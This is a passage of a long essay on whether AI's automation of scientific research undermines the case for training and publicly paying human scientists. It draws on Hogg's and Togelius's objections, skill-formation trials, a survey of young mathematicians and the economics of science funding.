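In December 2025 a panel at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, discussed how to replace people at every stage of research. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University who works on such methods himself, stood up and told the panellists that their work was evil. In *Please, don't automate science!*, Togelius (2025) recalls pointing out that the room was full of young researchers who loved science and found meaning in it. One panellist answered that people might do science as they now play chess, working far from the frontier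 and perhaps filling in gaps that AI systems had left. Togelius loves games, but he does not think playing them is as meaningful as advancing human knowledge.

The comparison with chess holds for the pleasure of discovery. Someone who finds a clever sacrifice doesn't mind that a computer would have found it in a second, and an amateur who works out a proof alone can be just as pleased with it, even if it has been in textbooks for a century.

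But chess has no purpose outside the game. Its rules define winning, and tournaments forbid computer help, so two people can still find out which of them is better. Scientists could also agree to compete without machines, but they would be competing to rediscover what machines had already found. If a machine has already worked out how a protein folds, nobody else can be the first to find out, and patients who need a drug based on that discovery don't care who was first.

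The panellist's hobby would be better than chess in one way. If AI systems left a question unanswered because their compute had more valuable uses, a person who answered it would add to human knowledge, even if only with a list of the beetles in one valley. Togelius would probably consider this a poor substitute for working at the frontier of research.

Another panellist asked him a harder question, whether he would really prefer the joy of doing science to a cure for cancer. He replied that people will cure cancer eventually, and that curing it sooner would not be worth never being able to do science again. He objects only to "strong" automation, which makes people redundant, and not to AI that helps them. One argument for his view is that a delay ends when the cure arrives, while the loss of science would affect every later generation. But without strong automation, later discoveries would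 also come more slowly, and most of the people who died waiting for them would not be the ones who had enjoyed the research.

### Why astrophysicists do astrophysics

That trade-off is much less painful in a science like astronomy, which doesn't cure disease. In *The Last Astronomers*, Sokol (2026) describes a talk at New York University in September 2025, during which an AI system called Denario wrote astrophysics papers on a screen behind the speaker. The speaker told the audience, mostly graduate students, that nobody needed graduate students any more. One of them, Matthew Daunt, told the astrophysicist David Hogg "I'm not cattle" at a meeting straight after the talk.

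The incident prompted Hogg to write *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026), which starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that people are always ends and never merely means. A professor who gives a student a task must do so because the student will benefit, and not only because the task needs doing. Hogg dislikes hearing that an AI model can do something "better than a graduate student", since the student is there to learn.

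His most disputed claim is that astrophysicists don't do astrophysics to find out the answers. He argues that anyone able to earn a PhD in the subject could make far more money elsewhere and pay several astrophysicists to work on the same question, which would answer it sooner. Jim Simons, who made a fortune from a hedge fund and gave much of it to science, did roughly that. People who do the research themselves must therefore want to do it, and not just to know the result.

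This proves less than Hogg claims. Someone who climbs a mountain that has a cable car wants more than the view, but may still want the view. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Sokol that what she loves is "to chase the truth". She thinks that astronomers should use machines if machines can reach truths faster, and that hiding the truth so people can feel they discovered it would be "very narcissistic, in a way".

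Hogg also argues that astrophysics has no "clinical value", by which he means practical use. His test is whether anything outside the science would fail if a result were wrong. If biologists are wrong about a protein, a drug based on their work may fail. But nothing fails if the universe is 13.79 billion years old rather than 13.77 billion. He makes an exception for the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Telescopes and satellites have also led to useful technology, some of it for aiming weapons, but that comes from building the instruments, not from what astronomers learn with them.

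Because astrophysics has no practical use, putting people first does little harm. Nobody dies if a measurement of the universe's age arrives ten years late. But taxpayers also have less reason to want the measurement. Hogg accepts this and describes nearly all funding for astrophysics as a gift, which astrophysicists have a duty not to waste. He admits that this duty is in tension with his first principle. If a machine can make a measurement for a hundredth of the price, a student's need to learn is a reason to let the student do it, but the duty not to waste gifts is a reason to use the machine.

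### Two policies Hogg rejects

Hogg considers two extreme ways for astrophysicists to respond to AI. Under the first, "let-them-cook", they would let AI models design, carry out and write up as many projects as possible, and people would mainly read and discuss the results. He estimates how many papers this might produce:

speed advantage of one copy (10^5) × copies running at once (10^4) = 10^9

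The first number is the ratio of the months a capable team needs for a project to the minutes an AI model needs. The second is his guess at how many copies of the model could run on the computers that American astronomers already control. By these estimates, machines could write papers up to a billion times faster than one person. At that upper rate, if a person writes one paper a year, the machines would write a billion. To read them all, each of 5,000 astrophysicists would have to read 200,000 papers a year, or about 550 a day.

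This is an estimate of what the computers could do, not a forecast. Hogg doubts that there are a billion good ideas for projects each year, and some projects need a lot of computing of their own. But a shortage of ideas would not help human scientists much, because the computers would still get to nearly all the good ones first.

A let-them-cook policy, which hands research over to AI, would still produce knowledge, and the public could still enjoy it. Hogg rejects the policy because nobody becomes an astrophysicist by reading. He argues that people who hand over the work gradually stop being astrophysicists, and that astrophysics dies out at universities.

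The second policy, "ban-and-punish", would forbid AI for everything except menial tasks. Research would go on much as it did in 2019, but astrophysicists would have to police one another, and AI-written work would become harder to detect as the models improved. Hogg also thinks a ban would violate academic freedom and waste funders' money. He wants something in between but admits he has not found it. He likes one colleague's suggestion that scientists should ask an AI model only for help they would ask of a colleague who isn't a co-author. They could ask it to find a paper, for example, but not to write one. His only firm recommendation is that scientists disclose how they use AI.

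### Whether scientists' enjoyment is a reason to pay them

If research is good for the people who do it, the premise that only its results matter is false, but it doesn't follow that anyone else should pay for the research.

Suppose an astronomer earns $100,000 a year from a public grant and could earn $180,000 in finance. She values the pleasure of doing astronomy at $120,000 a year, so her current job is worth $220,000 a year to her, or $40,000 more than the job in finance. If taxpayers cared only about her happiness, they could give her $40,000 a year to take the finance job instead. She would be just as happy, and they would save $60,000 a year.

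If AI had taken the finance job as well, she would need another source of income. But a government that wanted to support people without work could pay her whether or not she did research, and it would have no reason to pay astronomers more than former accountants. She could then do astronomy in her own time.

Kant's principle forbids a university to treat a student as a mere tool, but it doesn't require the university to admit her, because not admitting her doesn't treat her as a tool. The principle has more force once people have started. A government that encouraged thousands of students to begin research degrees may owe them a chance to finish, or help switching to something else, even if no more students are admitted.

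The salary is therefore justified only if someone other than the astronomer benefits. Hogg lists several such benefits, including the public's love of astronomy, which might justify a subsidy as it does for museums. Another is the training of people who go on to other technical work, which Hogg says is the explicit reason Germany's Max Planck Society supports astrophysics.

### What a PhD is for

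PhD students in the sciences learn by doing research that somebody else also wants done, so universities have not had to decide whether they pay students to work or to learn. AI may force them to decide. In March 2026 the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz reported that Claude, under his close supervision, had taken two weeks to produce a publishable paper that would normally take a year. Sokol reports that Schwartz compared the model to a second-year graduate student. If universities hire students for their output, they might stop hiring students at that level, which would soon leave them without more experienced students.

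The cosmologist Minas Karamanis, whom Sokol quotes, thinks students develop their intuition through the dull work that AI now takes over. He argues that every hour of confusion helps build what a student will later need for original work. A mathematician surveyed in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) gave a similar account. Their first paper came about because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could probably do those calculations today, but the younger student would lose a first project and a mentor.

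If AI lowers the value of students' research, the net cost of training them will rise, even for a university that cares only about teaching. Suppose a student costs $80,000 a year and does research worth $60,000. Training the student costs a net $20,000 a year, or $100,000 over five years. If AI can do the same research for $2,000, the student's work is worth only that much, and the five-year net cost rises to $390,000, though the student may learn just as much as before. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites several economic models of the same problem in companies, where automating the simplest tasks removes the way junior staff pick up unwritten skills.

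Most people who earn a PhD in astrophysics go into other work, such as technology, finance or engineering, and Hogg says that only a few of his own students have become research astrophysicists. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026), of MIT's mathematics department, note that mathematicians who leave universities have also had excellent job prospects because of their analytical skills, and they expect employers to go on needing those skills. That expectation is the weak point in the case for a PhD as general training, because an AI system that could outperform mathematicians at mathematics might also outperform them at financial modelling.

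A PhD also shows employers what a person can do. One survey respondent asked how a hiring committee would recognise a good mathematician if AI could reproduce the applicant's papers. Etingof and Gerovitch would rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations, which test what a person understands. Such tests would make a PhD harder to fake, but they would not create jobs for graduates.

### Whether AI help weakens skills

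If students can learn as well with AI doing much of the work, a PhD could be quicker and cheaper. The evidence so far suggests that how well they learn depends on how they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the study had 52 participants and assigned the assistant at random. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

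Anthropic reports that people who had used AI scored 50% on average, while those who had worked without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI model's work. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about three-quarters of the others. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

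This was a single task with a quiz soon afterwards, and a PhD takes years. Other trials reviewed by Fan show harm in some cases and benefits in others:

| Trial | Participants | Effect on later work without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | About 1,000 school mathematics students, across all groups | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot that gave hints | The same trial | No detectable harm |
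| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 people in several trials | Worse, mostly among people who asked for solutions |
| Barcaui | 120 students | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | Better, mostly among people who asked for explanations |

The two chatbots in the first trial used the same AI model. Students who got hints also did better than the others on the practice problems, so the teachers did not have to choose between good practice results and learning. In the trials by Liu and by Contractor and Reyes, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

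Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is weakening skills across society. None of these trials followed research students, but they suggest that a loss of skill can be avoided. A funder worried about such a loss could require students to attempt problems before seeing an AI solution, and could occasionally test them without AI. Students may resist if their competitors are publishing faster. One student who avoids AI told Brandenberger and colleagues that classmates who use it have more publications and may look better to employers.

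### What young mathematicians say they will do

Brandenberger and her two co-authors at MIT surveyed 268 mathematicians without secure jobs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were graduate students, and the rest were postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD. Of those surveyed, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

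*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports further figures from the survey's charts. Only 9% of respondents thought they had become more likely to stay. 77% said AI had made them feel less motivated to do research, while 10% said it had made them feel more motivated, and 76% expected it to make permanent academic jobs harder to get.

The 70% would include someone whose chance of staying fell only from 90% to 85%, so it isn't the share who will leave. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to. Brandenberger's team sent the survey out through colleagues and group chats and warns that it isn't a rigorous study. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results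 on 6 October, so the mood may have worsened since.

The survey also asked whether people would still want the career if mathematicians' main creative task became "proof digestion", such as giving talks and writing textbooks about proofs already checked. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than half said no. Yet the most common reason they gave for doing mathematics was to understand a subject deeply, followed by creating or appreciating beauty, and then solving problems.

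These answers may be compatible, even though people who want understanding above all are refusing a job devoted to it. For some people, finding a proof is part of understanding it. One respondent wrote that reading an AI proof is like crossing a bridge between two mountains without ever having touched the rock in the valley below. Every plank is solid, but the walker doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. Others disagree, including one who wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

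Money may explain some of the reluctance too. One respondent doubted that anyone would pay for proof digestion on a large scale, and feared that most people promoting the idea already had permanent jobs. If others share that doubt, some of those who said no might accept the work if it came with a secure salary. If pay is not the obstacle, a government that wanted people to understand what machines discover could have trouble recruiting enough of them, and might have to let those it hired do some research of their own to keep them.

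### Training people who may not be needed

Research students take years to train, and by the time they finish, AI may be able to do everything they have learned. But if a government stops training them and later finds it needs them, it can't replace them quickly. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, fears that this could happen by accident. In *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, which Proofs and Prompts published in 2026, he repeats his warning that mathematics is "about to lose an entire generation", and urges students who dislike where the field is going to stay and change it.

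Training researchers is like buying insurance. Suppose training a group of them costs $1 billion, and lacking them when needed would cost $20 billion. The training is worth paying for if the chance of needing them is above 5%, so even someone who was 90% sure that machines would take over research should pay for it. Nobody knows the real figures, and they must differ between fields. A shortage of people able to check AI-designed drugs could be very expensive, while a shortage of astrophysicists would do little practical harm. The insurance argument is therefore weakest in astrophysics, the field where Hogg finds it easiest to put people first.

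It also doesn't justify training as many people as before. Suppose a country has 8,000 academic mathematicians, and each can train another every five years. If the number fell to 1,000, it would take 15 years to get back to 8,000, even if nobody retired. If it fell to 4,000, it would take only five. Keeping half of them would preserve most of the ability to recover, at half the cost. If the number fell far enough, though, whole specialities would have nobody left to teach them, and students would have to learn those from books or AI.

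Training scientists as insurance protects the public, but the students bear much of the risk. A 23-year-old who spends five years preparing for a job that disappears has lost those years, even if taxpayers were right to want a reserve of experts. Under Hogg's principle, a government that trains people only in case it needs them is treating them as means, unless the training also benefits them. It could offer them secure posts afterwards or teach them skills they can use elsewhere. It could at least tell them before they start that the job they are training for may not exist.

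## Why governments pay for science

Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*, imagine that AI alone can solve any mathematical problem that people and AI can solve together. The two mathematicians don't think this is true yet, but they want to know what would happen to their profession if it were. One prediction they consider is that public agencies, charities and companies would stop paying people to do mathematical research. For science as a whole, the argument for cutting public funding needs three claims:

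1. Governments fund science for its results.
2. AI gives the same results for less.
3. The results will appear without public money.

A government could stop funding research only if the results it wanted would appear without public money. If the results still required public money but AI could produce them more cheaply than people, the government should keep its research budget and spend it on AI. It would have a reason to pay human scientists if it wanted something from science that AI could not provide.

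### Why firms supply too little knowledge

The standard case for public funding comes from the economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* treats research as the production of information and explains why private firms will do too little of it.

Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against failure, because a researcher who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. Firms also struggle to charge for what they discover. Arrow imagines tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose benefits, and so does another inventor who goes on to test chemically related metals, but the discoverer can't collect from all of them. Selling the information directly is also hard, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they know it, and by then they have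 it for free.

Suppose a discovery costs $10 million and is worth $1 million to each of 50 firms. The research is worth doing, because the benefits exceed the cost by $40 million. But a discoverer who could collect from only six of the firms would lose $4 million, and so would not do the research.

A stronger patent would let the discoverer charge more firms, but sharing information costs almost nothing, so a price that deters someone who could have used it loses the benefit and saves almost nothing. The harm is greater if the patent covers something other researchers need. *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (Nelson, 2006) describes a patent on an antibody that recognises stem cells, which also claimed other antibodies that could do the same. In Nelson's view, this amounted to owning the natural feature of the cells that the antibodies attach to. Arrow expected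 firms to underinvest most in basic research, because its output is mainly used in more research.

If machines tested the metal instead of people, the discoverer still could not collect from everyone who benefited. Arrow's argument is about who should pay for knowledge, so it applies whether people or machines produce it. A government could therefore accept the whole argument and still spend its entire research budget on compute.

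AI could weaken or strengthen the argument for public funding. A firm hardly needs insurance against failure if an attempt costs a few dollars of computing. But if AI helps rivals copy a discovery within days, the discoverer will have less time to profit from it.

The biochemist Terence Kealey rejects the case for government funding. He points out that science has often followed technology. For example, metallurgy arose because steel was valuable, and solid-state physics grew after the invention of the transistor. In *A Science Funding Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Nelson replies that university research in such fields still helps industry advance. The value of steel may explain why people wanted metallurgy, but a steelmaker that paid for all the research would also have helped its competitors.

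Another objection to Arrow's argument is that firms do a great deal of research. The essay *R and D is a huge externality* puts private spending on R&D in the United States at about four times public spending. But most business R&D is development, which ends in a product a firm can sell, and businesses pay for only about a third of American basic research.

Nelson later found the argument incomplete, because showing that firms do something badly doesn't explain why universities do it well. In 1959 he had preferred universities and public laboratories to company ones because they were more likely to publish what they found. A government could also get machine research published, by funding it on condition that anyone may read the results.

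### What research has been worth

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate what society gets for its spending on research. They imagine that everyone stops doing research for a year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. Society saves one year's spending, but productivity stays a year behind where it would have been, for ever. In their simplest calculation,

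benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ share of GDP spent on R&D

where the discount rate is the annual rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones. American incomes per person grow by about 1.8% a year and R&D takes about 2.7% of GDP. With a discount rate of 5%, a dollar of research brings $13.30 in benefits.

That figure is based on the assumptions that research produces all growth in income per person and that the benefits arrive at once. If they took 20 years, a dollar spent on research would bring $4.90 in benefits. Many ideas are useless until somebody builds them into machines or buildings, and counting the full cost of that investment lowers the benefit to $4. Adding the value of longer lives would raise it. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate.

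These are averages, but a government setting a budget needs to know how much one more dollar would return. Jones and Summers estimate between $3.70 and $11.40, before allowing for delays or investment in equipment. The range is wide because nobody knows how much each discovery makes the next one easier or harder.

Their calculation covers all research, whoever pays for it. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined major changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five US federal agencies. When Congress increased funding for civilian research, business productivity rose gradually, and the effects were clearest after 8 to 15 years. They estimate an annual return of 140% to 210%, and credit government-funded civilian research with at least a fifth of the growth in business productivity. They found little sign that military research raised productivity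 within 15 years.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when public funding for civilian research rose, companies also spent slightly more on their own research. This fits the argument in the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) that open research guides private research and makes it more useful. Companies might therefore do less research themselves if public funding were cut. In a later paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) note that recent efforts to reduce the US deficit mostly spared civilian research, and warn that cutting it could damage growth more than those efforts did.

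High returns justify having a science budget but give little reason to spend it on people. If machines produced the same growth for a tenth of the money, the simple calculation would give a return of $133 per dollar instead of $13.30, even though none of the money would go to human scientists.

### What AI companies give away

AI companies seem to be supplying knowledge for free, which Arrow thought firms would not do. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results for free in October 2026, and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also free to read. Taxpayers might not need to pay for knowledge if companies will supply it for free.

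But a famous proof is advertising for the model that found it, and companies charge for their models. As Arrow would have predicted, OpenAI gave away its October results, which are hard to charge for, but did not release its best mathematical model, which is easy to charge for.

The release was also cheap publicity. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours of computing at $10 an hour, the total cost was about $120,000. A company has much less reason to give away a drug that took years of trials, and it may lose interest even in theorems. Kontorovich doubts that, once the novelty has worn off, anyone will pay the electricity bill for mathematics that nobody understands.

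The problems the companies choose may not suit mathematics either. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a declaration that calls the use of mathematical problems as benchmarks "detrimental to the science of mathematics". *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) predicts that market forces will take over pure mathematics until it is once again inseparable from practical use. Companies seeking publicity or sales would choose famous or useful problems, so they would have little reason to pay for work on an obscure question in algebra.

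OpenAI also received knowledge for free. Its Navier–Stokes agents relied on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published. Arrow calls information the major input to research apart from the inventor's talent, so a company that gives away its results may still have needed other people's results to produce them.

Still, in pure mathematics the claim that results will appear without public money may be nearly true. If a theorem costs a few hundred dollars, a charity or an amateur could pay for it. The claim is much weaker for research that needs a telescope, a clinical trial or 20 years of measurements.

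### Cheaper research and the size of the budget

When something becomes cheaper, people sometimes spend more on it. Whether a government should do so with research depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the amount worth buying rises when the price falls by 1%. If it stays the same as the price changes, then

new ideal spending ÷ old ideal spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

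The table shows what happens if the price of research falls to a tenth of what it was.

| Elasticity of demand | Research worth buying, compared with before | Ideal spending, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 316% |

If research became ten times cheaper, an agency that wants a single catalogue of dangerous asteroids could spend a tenth as much, but a medical funder that could previously afford to study only common diseases might find hundreds of rare ones worth studying too. Nobody knows how much demand for science as a whole would grow as its cost fell. The OECD essay cites survey evidence from 1996 that the cost of working at the leading edge tends to grow faster than technology reduces it. That suggests budgets won't shrink by themselves, though part of the growth in costs may come from laboratories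 competing to own the newest equipment.

AI may also reduce the cost of research by less than it reduces the cost of the thinking involved. If it cuts half of a project's costs by 90% and leaves the other half unchanged, the project still costs 55% as much as before. Ideal spending would then fall to 74% of its previous level at an elasticity of 0.5, or rise to 135% at 1.5. AI tools also need people or machines to collect, store and validate data, and systems combining AI with robots are unlikely to be cheap, according to the OECD essay.

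A larger budget need not mean more money for scientists. Salaries and benefits make up 44% of what American universities spend on research. If the budget grew to 3.16 times its present size and that share fell below 14%, universities would spend less on people than they do today.

### Whether to wait for better AI

If research is about to become cheaper, a government might save money by delaying it. Suppose a project costs $100 million now or $50 million next year, and the annual interest rate is 5%. The project yields the same benefit every year forever, starting a year after the government pays for it.

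A government that waits can invest its $100 million, have $105 million a year later, pay $50 million for the project and keep $55 million. But it loses one year's benefit, so waiting is better only if the benefit is less than $55 million a year.

Research may return 55% a year, which few investments do. In Jones and Summers's simplest calculation, $100 million of research yields $67 million a year, so the government should start at once. However, the benefits of research often come late, which makes them worth less today. If the benefits began ten years later than in this example, the project would need to yield about $90 million a year to be worth starting now. With the 6.5-year delay that Jones and Summers consider typical, it would need to yield about $76 million, so the average project should wait.

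Basic research can take 20 years to pay off, so it has the weakest case for hurrying, even though it has the strongest case for public money. But the wait need not be long. If the price halved again the following year, the benefit needed to justify starting would also halve, to $27.5 million, and a project worth $30 million a year would start after a one-year wait.

The calculation assumes that whoever could do the project this year can still do it next year. Jones and Summers make the same assumption when they imagine research stopping and then resuming with exactly the same projects. But a research team may not stay together for a year without salaries, and breaking up a team that takes years to train could cost more than the government saved by waiting.

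Nor can anyone be sure that the price will halve. If there is only some chance of that, and otherwise the price stays the same, then for any project worth doing at the full price

benefit needed to start now = $5 million + $50 million × chance that the price halves

Forecasts about AI are the best available guide to that chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive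 abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

These forecasts are about different things, since AI could replace the best AI researchers before the best biologists, and a minimal AGI might not match the best researchers in any field. They also don't cover what research will cost. An AI system as good as the best doctor would still need patients for a trial.

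But suppose that AI that beats top experts would halve the price of the project, and that 2028 is a year away. A forecaster who gave such AI a 35% chance of arriving by then would start the project now if it were worth more than $22.5 million a year, while one who gave it a 65% chance would require $37.5 million. They would disagree only if the project's value fell between those figures.

The differences between the forecasts also matter less for longer commitments. Hassabis's latest date is 2029, while a student who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 will finish in 2032. If the expected change comes at any time between 2027 and 2029, it will come before the student graduates. The greater risk is that the forecasts are all wrong in the same direction. Until November, even the AI Futures Project author who expected the change soonest gave only even odds of it happening before 2029, and forecasts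 that changed so quickly could change back. A funder should therefore be wary of any plan that works only if the change comes in a particular year.

### What governments want besides results

Governments have other reasons to pay for science, some of which would survive even if AI did research better than people.

| Reason | When it would survive | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | If employers or the public still need their skills | Teaching, and as much research as people need to learn |
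| Capacity to use discoveries | While people can't safely leave the decisions to AI | Experts in government, hospitals and industry |
| Culture | As long as people value it | A modest number of scientists, and public access to their work |
| National capability | As long as countries compete or distrust one another | Compute, models and some experts |
| Independence from companies | While a few companies control the best AI | Public compute, and experts the companies don't employ |

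Training researchers was part of the purpose of public science funding from the start. According to the OECD essay, Britain set up the forerunner of its research councils in 1916 largely to increase the supply of skilled researchers, and the same concern motivated Vannevar Bush's 1945 report on American science, *The Endless Frontier*. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in civilian research funding also raised the number of science and engineering doctorates. Part of the return they measured may therefore have come from the additional trained researchers rather than from research findings.

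Governments have therefore not funded science only for its results, but they may not keep paying for training in the same way. Arrow called it "something of a lucky accident" that teaching and research go well together, and this would no longer be true if students' research had no value to others.

Kontorovich thinks students would pay for human expertise themselves. He argues that most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people, and cites the unpopularity of remote schooling during the pandemic. Universities would then need human experts even if all outside funding for their research disappeared. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* observes that most mathematics departments justify their size mainly by undergraduate teaching, so student demand might keep many of them open. Koberda is less confident.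 He asks why an AI system couldn't become better company than a human teacher, and fears that a decline lasting decades could break the tradition beyond repair. If Kontorovich is right, taxpayers have less reason to fund the experts, because universities would employ them anyway.

Companies do research partly so that they can recognise and use what others discover, and the same applies to countries. A health ministry that employs nobody who understands vaccines will have trouble choosing between two of them, even if both designs are free. An AI adviser could provide much of the missing expertise, but the ministry would then need some way to judge the adviser.

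Military research is the clearest evidence that governments want more than economic growth from science, because the United States has paid for a great deal of it despite no obvious effect on productivity. But if machines do the research, national capability may not require many scientists. A country that fears losing access to foreign technology might then get more security from its own chips and power stations than from more physicists.

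The need for experts who are independent of companies is the reason for public funding that automation strengthens most. Suppose a company's AI designs a drug, analyses the trial and writes the application for approval. A regulator could check the application with a rival company's AI, but both systems might make the same mistake, and both companies might prefer looser rules. Publicly employed experts with their own computers would give the regulator another way to check. That might take hundreds of people in each important field, but probably not the tens of thousands who now do research in some fields.

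### The case for mathematicians

Mathematics is a good test of these reasons because AI has already taken over much of the proving. Etingof and Gerovitch say that mathematics is a way of discovering truths, a part of human culture, a source of tools for other fields and a way of developing people's minds. They argue that society will need mathematicians for all four.

The weakest reasons that *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) gives for still needing human mathematicians rest on jobs that AI might also do. The paper predicts that mathematicians will choose and rank questions, but accepts that AI may eventually do this better. It also predicts that they will interpret what machines discover, but notes that chatbots already explain some papers better than the people who wrote them, and that AI may come to lead in mathematical understanding too. If it does, a reader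 who only wants a clear explanation will not need a human interpreter.

Etingof and Gerovitch also mention that donors have endowed many posts for academic mathematics, and that universities generally can't use the money for anything else. This is a good reason to expect some mathematicians to keep their jobs, but it has no bearing on whether taxpayers should pay for more. Their point that society has long supported pure mathematics for the sake of knowledge has a similar weakness, because society did so when only humans could supply that knowledge.

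The cultural reason is stronger, because a culture needs people to take part in it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* recounts the mathematician Timothy Gowers's fear of a future with plenty of mathematics but no community of human experts. He imagines mathematicians choosing from a "vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and writing books about what they find. A public that values orchestras might well pay for this work, although the right number of mathematicians to fund would be as hard to calculate as the right number of violinists.

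Etingof and Gerovitch's best argument is that mathematicians form an "intellectual reserve", which they compare in their summary to a fire department. Like the case for training scientists as insurance, the argument starts from not knowing which experts society will need, but they add that experts keep their skills only by using them. By this reasoning, a government shouldn't dismiss its mathematicians merely because machines proved all the important theorems in a given year, just as a town doesn't close its fire station after a year without fires.

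Comparing mathematicians to firefighters works only if there could be emergencies that AI can't handle. If AI can solve every problem, mathematicians will be needed when people lose access to it or have reason to distrust it. A company might withdraw its best model, for example, or two models might disagree about whether a bridge design is safe. Koberda makes the related argument that people must be able to understand and evaluate what machines do to govern themselves. But reliable AI would be a reason to keep fewer mathematicians in reserve, just as good sprinklers are a reason to have fewer firefighters.

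A government that paid for a reserve of human mathematicians would need to know whether they could work without AI, and it could no longer tell from their papers. Kontorovich thinks it could find out by questioning them. In his experience, three to five minutes of a job talk are enough to discover that someone hasn't mastered a difficult piece of mathematics, even though mastering it takes three to five years.

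## What public money would buy

If AI took over much of the thinking in research, a government would have to decide whether to spend its research budget on scientists, laboratories, computing or checks on existing results. It would also need a way to choose between grant applications that anyone could write in minutes with AI.

### What governments are doing

The American government's plan is *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote for the president. Kratsios expects AI to make ideas plentiful, which would leave progress dependent on physical experiments, manufacturing and institutions. He imagines "trillions of AI agents" running experiments while people set directions and make judgements. His first goal is to give individual scientists priority over established institutions, so his plan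 still includes human scientists. Federal agencies had 90 days to submit plans for carrying out the report, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report* (2026).

The largest programme in the plan is the Genesis Mission. It began in November 2025 with an order directing the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers and data into a platform on which AI can run experiments (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025). On 22 July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission, extended it to more than 15 agencies and named 278 projects (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Even if the agencies spent the $5 billion in a single year, it would be about 2.5% of federal R&D spending, which Kratsios puts at roughly $200 billion.

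The mission's aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. There is no agreed way to measure that productivity. Kratsios himself warns that AI will make counts of papers and citations easy to inflate, so a doubling of papers would be weak evidence that the mission had succeeded.

Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* reports that China is building more than 90 very large research facilities, and that its spending on scientific capital, such as buildings and instruments, more than tripled between 2015 and 2024, growing about 13% a year. Britain set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 to study how to award research grants. Kratsios says it has already reported on awarding grants partly at random, having applicants review one another, and how consistent reviewers are. He wants a similar unit in every American science agency,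 with the power to run experiments on grant-making.

Critics of the American plan mostly object to the research cuts that accompany it. Ars Technica's *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age" of science* (2026) describes the plan as odd coming from an administration that has proposed crippling cuts to research. *美呼吁对“僵化”的科学体系进行重大改革* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the reactions of several American scientists. The astrophysicist Keivan Stassun, whom Trump dismissed from the board that oversees the National Science Foundation (NSF), compared the plan to cutting down apple trees in the hope of more apple pie. Neal Lane, a science adviser to President Clinton, expects the government to use the report to justify further cuts. If he is right, the money for Genesis may replace other research funding instead of adding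 to it.

### Salaries or shared facilities

Republic of Science, a newsletter whose author works in philanthropy, argues that public money should move from ideas towards the equipment that tests them. The money could buy microscopes that cost tens of millions of dollars, particle beams for studying materials, or supercomputers. Astronomers and particle physicists have more hypotheses than they can test, so each field already meets every few years to agree on which telescopes or accelerators it needs most.

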